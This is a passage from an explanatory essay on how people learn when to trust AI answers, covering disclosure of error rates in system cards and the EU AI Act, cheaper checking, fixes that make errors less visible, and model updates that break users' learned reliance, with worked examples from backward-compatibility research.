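The notes also made no clear difference to how much people said they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they would use it again. A developer who chose between designs by asking users' opinions could therefore have missed the benefit for the woodpeckers.

These notes appeared beside the cases they described. Stringham and colleagues instead taught people a model's weaknesses beforehand, and those people seemed to apply some of the descriptions to the wrong questions. The two experiments suggest that a developer who knows where a system fails should put the warning next to the relevant answers.

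### System cards and legal duties

Developers of large AI models usually publish system cards, which describe a model's test results, known limits and safety measures. The test results come largely from benchmarks, which are useful for comparing models. A user might learn that a model is better than its predecessor at difficult science questions, but she would still have to guess how often it will misread a lease or get a train time wrong.

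A comparison such as "half as many factual errors" also leaves out the actual error rate, which could have fallen from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Under the earlier rule of checking whenever the chance of an error is above 5%, she should check every answer in the first case and none in the second. A card would help her more if it gave error rates for common kinds of request and the number of questions each rate is based on.

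The European Union's AI Act requires this kind of disclosure for high-risk AI systems, which include those that sort job applications or assess whether people can repay a loan. Under Article 15, providers must state each system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in its instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people.

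These instructions are for the organisations that use the systems, such as an employer or a bank, and a job applicant may never see them. A general chatbot that helps someone write a tax letter is not normally a high-risk system. Under the 2024 text of the Act, these duties apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to those built into products such as machinery or medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

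### Cheaper checks and less visible errors

Users can learn an error rate for themselves if checking is easy enough. If the developer halves the effort of checking, the 5% threshold falls to 2.5%. A user who thinks the system errs 4% of the time would then have a reason to keep checking, and each check would give her some of the feedback that people in the adviser experiments needed.

Links to sources are the usual way to make checking easier, but people often don't open them. Warren and colleagues review earlier research in which people engaged more with evidence when it appeared within the answer, for example under an expandable button. Their own interviewees preferred short extracts beside the claims they support. In another experiment they cite, opening the sources helped people judge when to rely on an answer, although some still relied on it too much. People also seemed to find answers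 with sources more credible, which is a drawback if they take the links as proof without opening them.

Highlighting doubtful passages involves a similar trade-off. In one experiment that Warren and colleagues describe, highlights made people less likely to accept wrong answers but more likely to reject right ones.

A developer who improves a system can also make its errors harder to notice. Suppose a chatbot gets 20 of every 100 answers wrong. Ten of the errors are obvious to any reader, and the user can find the other ten only by looking something up. The obvious errors make her wary, so she looks up everything and catches all 20.

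The developer then fixes the ten obvious errors. The chatbot is now right 90% of the time instead of 80%, but every answer looks right. If she stops looking things up, ten errors in every 100 answers will end up in her work, where none did before. The improvement would help her if she kept checking as carefully.

Developers therefore have to be careful about fixing only the failures that users notice or mock, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry". If a fix covers one famous question but not the underlying weakness, users lose a warning sign of a weakness that is still there. Developers still have a commercial reason to make such fixes, since the experiments on easy errors show that these can damage trust more than other errors. A human-like presentation could add to the problem if it leads users to assume that a system that handles easy questions well has a single general ability.

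### Updates that break what users have learned

A user may spend months learning which answers she can accept without checking, and then the developer may replace the model. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose AI system predicts which patients will have to return to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and she has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98%, but she doesn't know that the remaining errors now fall on elderly patients.

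Bansal and colleagues studied such updates with an online game in which people decide whether objects on an assembly line are defective. An AI called Marvin recommends an answer. Players earn 4 cents for accepting a right recommendation and lose 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They can instead choose to get the correct answer for certain, which earns nothing. Marvin is right 80% of the time at first, so always accepting its recommendations also earns nothing on average. Players make money only by learning where Marvin fails, for example on blue squares.

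Halfway through 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For one group, the update was compatible with what players had learned: it removed some errors without adding new ones. Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares, for example. For another group, the update introduced errors on objects that Marvin had got right before. Players did better with the compatible update than with no update. They did worse with the incompatible update than with no update, even though it made Marvin more accurate, because they had to learn its weaknesses again.

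An update can eliminate most of a player's earnings. Before the update, a player who knows exactly where Marvin fails accepts 80 of every 100 recommendations, all correct, and earns $3.20. Suppose the update moves all the errors to other objects and she keeps using her old rule. She still accepts 80 recommendations, but 15 are now wrong. She earns $2.60 from the other 65 and loses $2.40, leaving 20 cents. Players in the game could recover because they saw the result of every decision. A chatbot user who no longer checks the answers for a task might take much longer to notice the new errors.

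For example, a user might ask a chatbot 100 questions a month. Half are date calculations, which she has learned to trust and no longer checks. The other half are requests for contract summaries, all of which she checks.

| | Accuracy before the update | Accuracy after the update | Errors a month before | Errors a month after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date calculations, unchecked | 98% | 90% | 1 | 5 |
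| Contract summaries, checked | 60% | 88% | 20 | 6 |
| All questions | 79% | 89% | 21 | 11 |

The developer can truthfully announce that average accuracy has risen by 10 points. Each month, the user has 14 fewer summaries to correct, but four more wrong dates reach her work. She is worse off if an unnoticed wrong date does more than 3.5 times (14/4) as much harm as having to correct a summary. If she looked only at the summaries, she would conclude that the chatbot had improved greatly, and she might trust its dates even more.

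Occasional checks would reveal the problem slowly. If she checked one date in 20 at random, the chatbot would on average have made 20 errors by the time she caught one. At five errors a month, that would take four months. A notice from the developer that date calculations had become less reliable would spare her most of those errors.

Bansal and colleagues measure this kind of change with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old system got right that the new one also gets right:

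compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right.

In the example, the old version got 49 dates and 30 contract summaries right, for a total of 79 correct answers. The new version could have kept at most 45 of those dates and all 30 summaries, so its compatibility score is at most 75/79, or about 95%. A developer who saw that score might think the update was safe. Like average accuracy, a single compatibility score can hide worse performance on one task.

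Compatibility can fall well below 95% in real updates. Bansal and colleagues trained simple models to predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set made every model more accurate, but compatibility with the earlier versions ranged from 40% to 76%. Few developers would release a model trained on only 200 examples, so these figures probably exaggerate how incompatible updates are in practice.

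Later models show the same problem. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined language models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Switching from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini turned 28% of the correct judgements into wrong ones with one standard prompt, and 11.5% with another. Some of the correct answers a user loses in an update may therefore be lost because the prompt suited the old model better, and rewriting the prompt could recover some of them.

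Going back to the old version can also introduce errors. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the correct judgements, but moving back lost 21.8% of those the newer model had got right. A user who has adapted to the new version would then have to adapt again.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one example, a teacher has five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, each with 15 students who pay $15 each. The older Qwen2.5 correctly calculated the week's income as $7,425. The newer Qwen3, with its reasoning mode switched off, gave $2,925, which is the income from only one weekday and Saturday. On one set of programming problems, the old models solved between 43 and 125, and their successors failed 10 to 17 of those.

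Users can't easily guess which answers an update will break. Sheng and Lu found that the new errors were not confined to the questions that were hardest for the old model or that it answered least confidently, especially on more difficult tasks. They also tested whether software could predict the errors from signals such as the new model's confidence or how much the two versions disagreed. The best signal depended on the task and the pair of models. They showed that a developer could use such signals to send risky questions back to the old model, but this requires keeping both versions running.

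Developers can also reduce new errors during training. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty for getting wrong what the old model had got right:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × penalty for new errors.

A larger λ makes the new model more compatible with the old one. In their tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could make the new model noticeably less accurate. For the chatbot user, penalizing only new errors in date calculations might be enough, but a developer would first have to know that people rely on the system for dates without checking.

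When developers don't provide this information, users can test an update by rerunning saved questions whose answers they have already verified. In the example, the new version gets wrong at least 8% of the dates that the old version got right. If the user reran 20 saved date questions that the old version had answered correctly, she would have at least an 82% chance of finding a new error on the first day.
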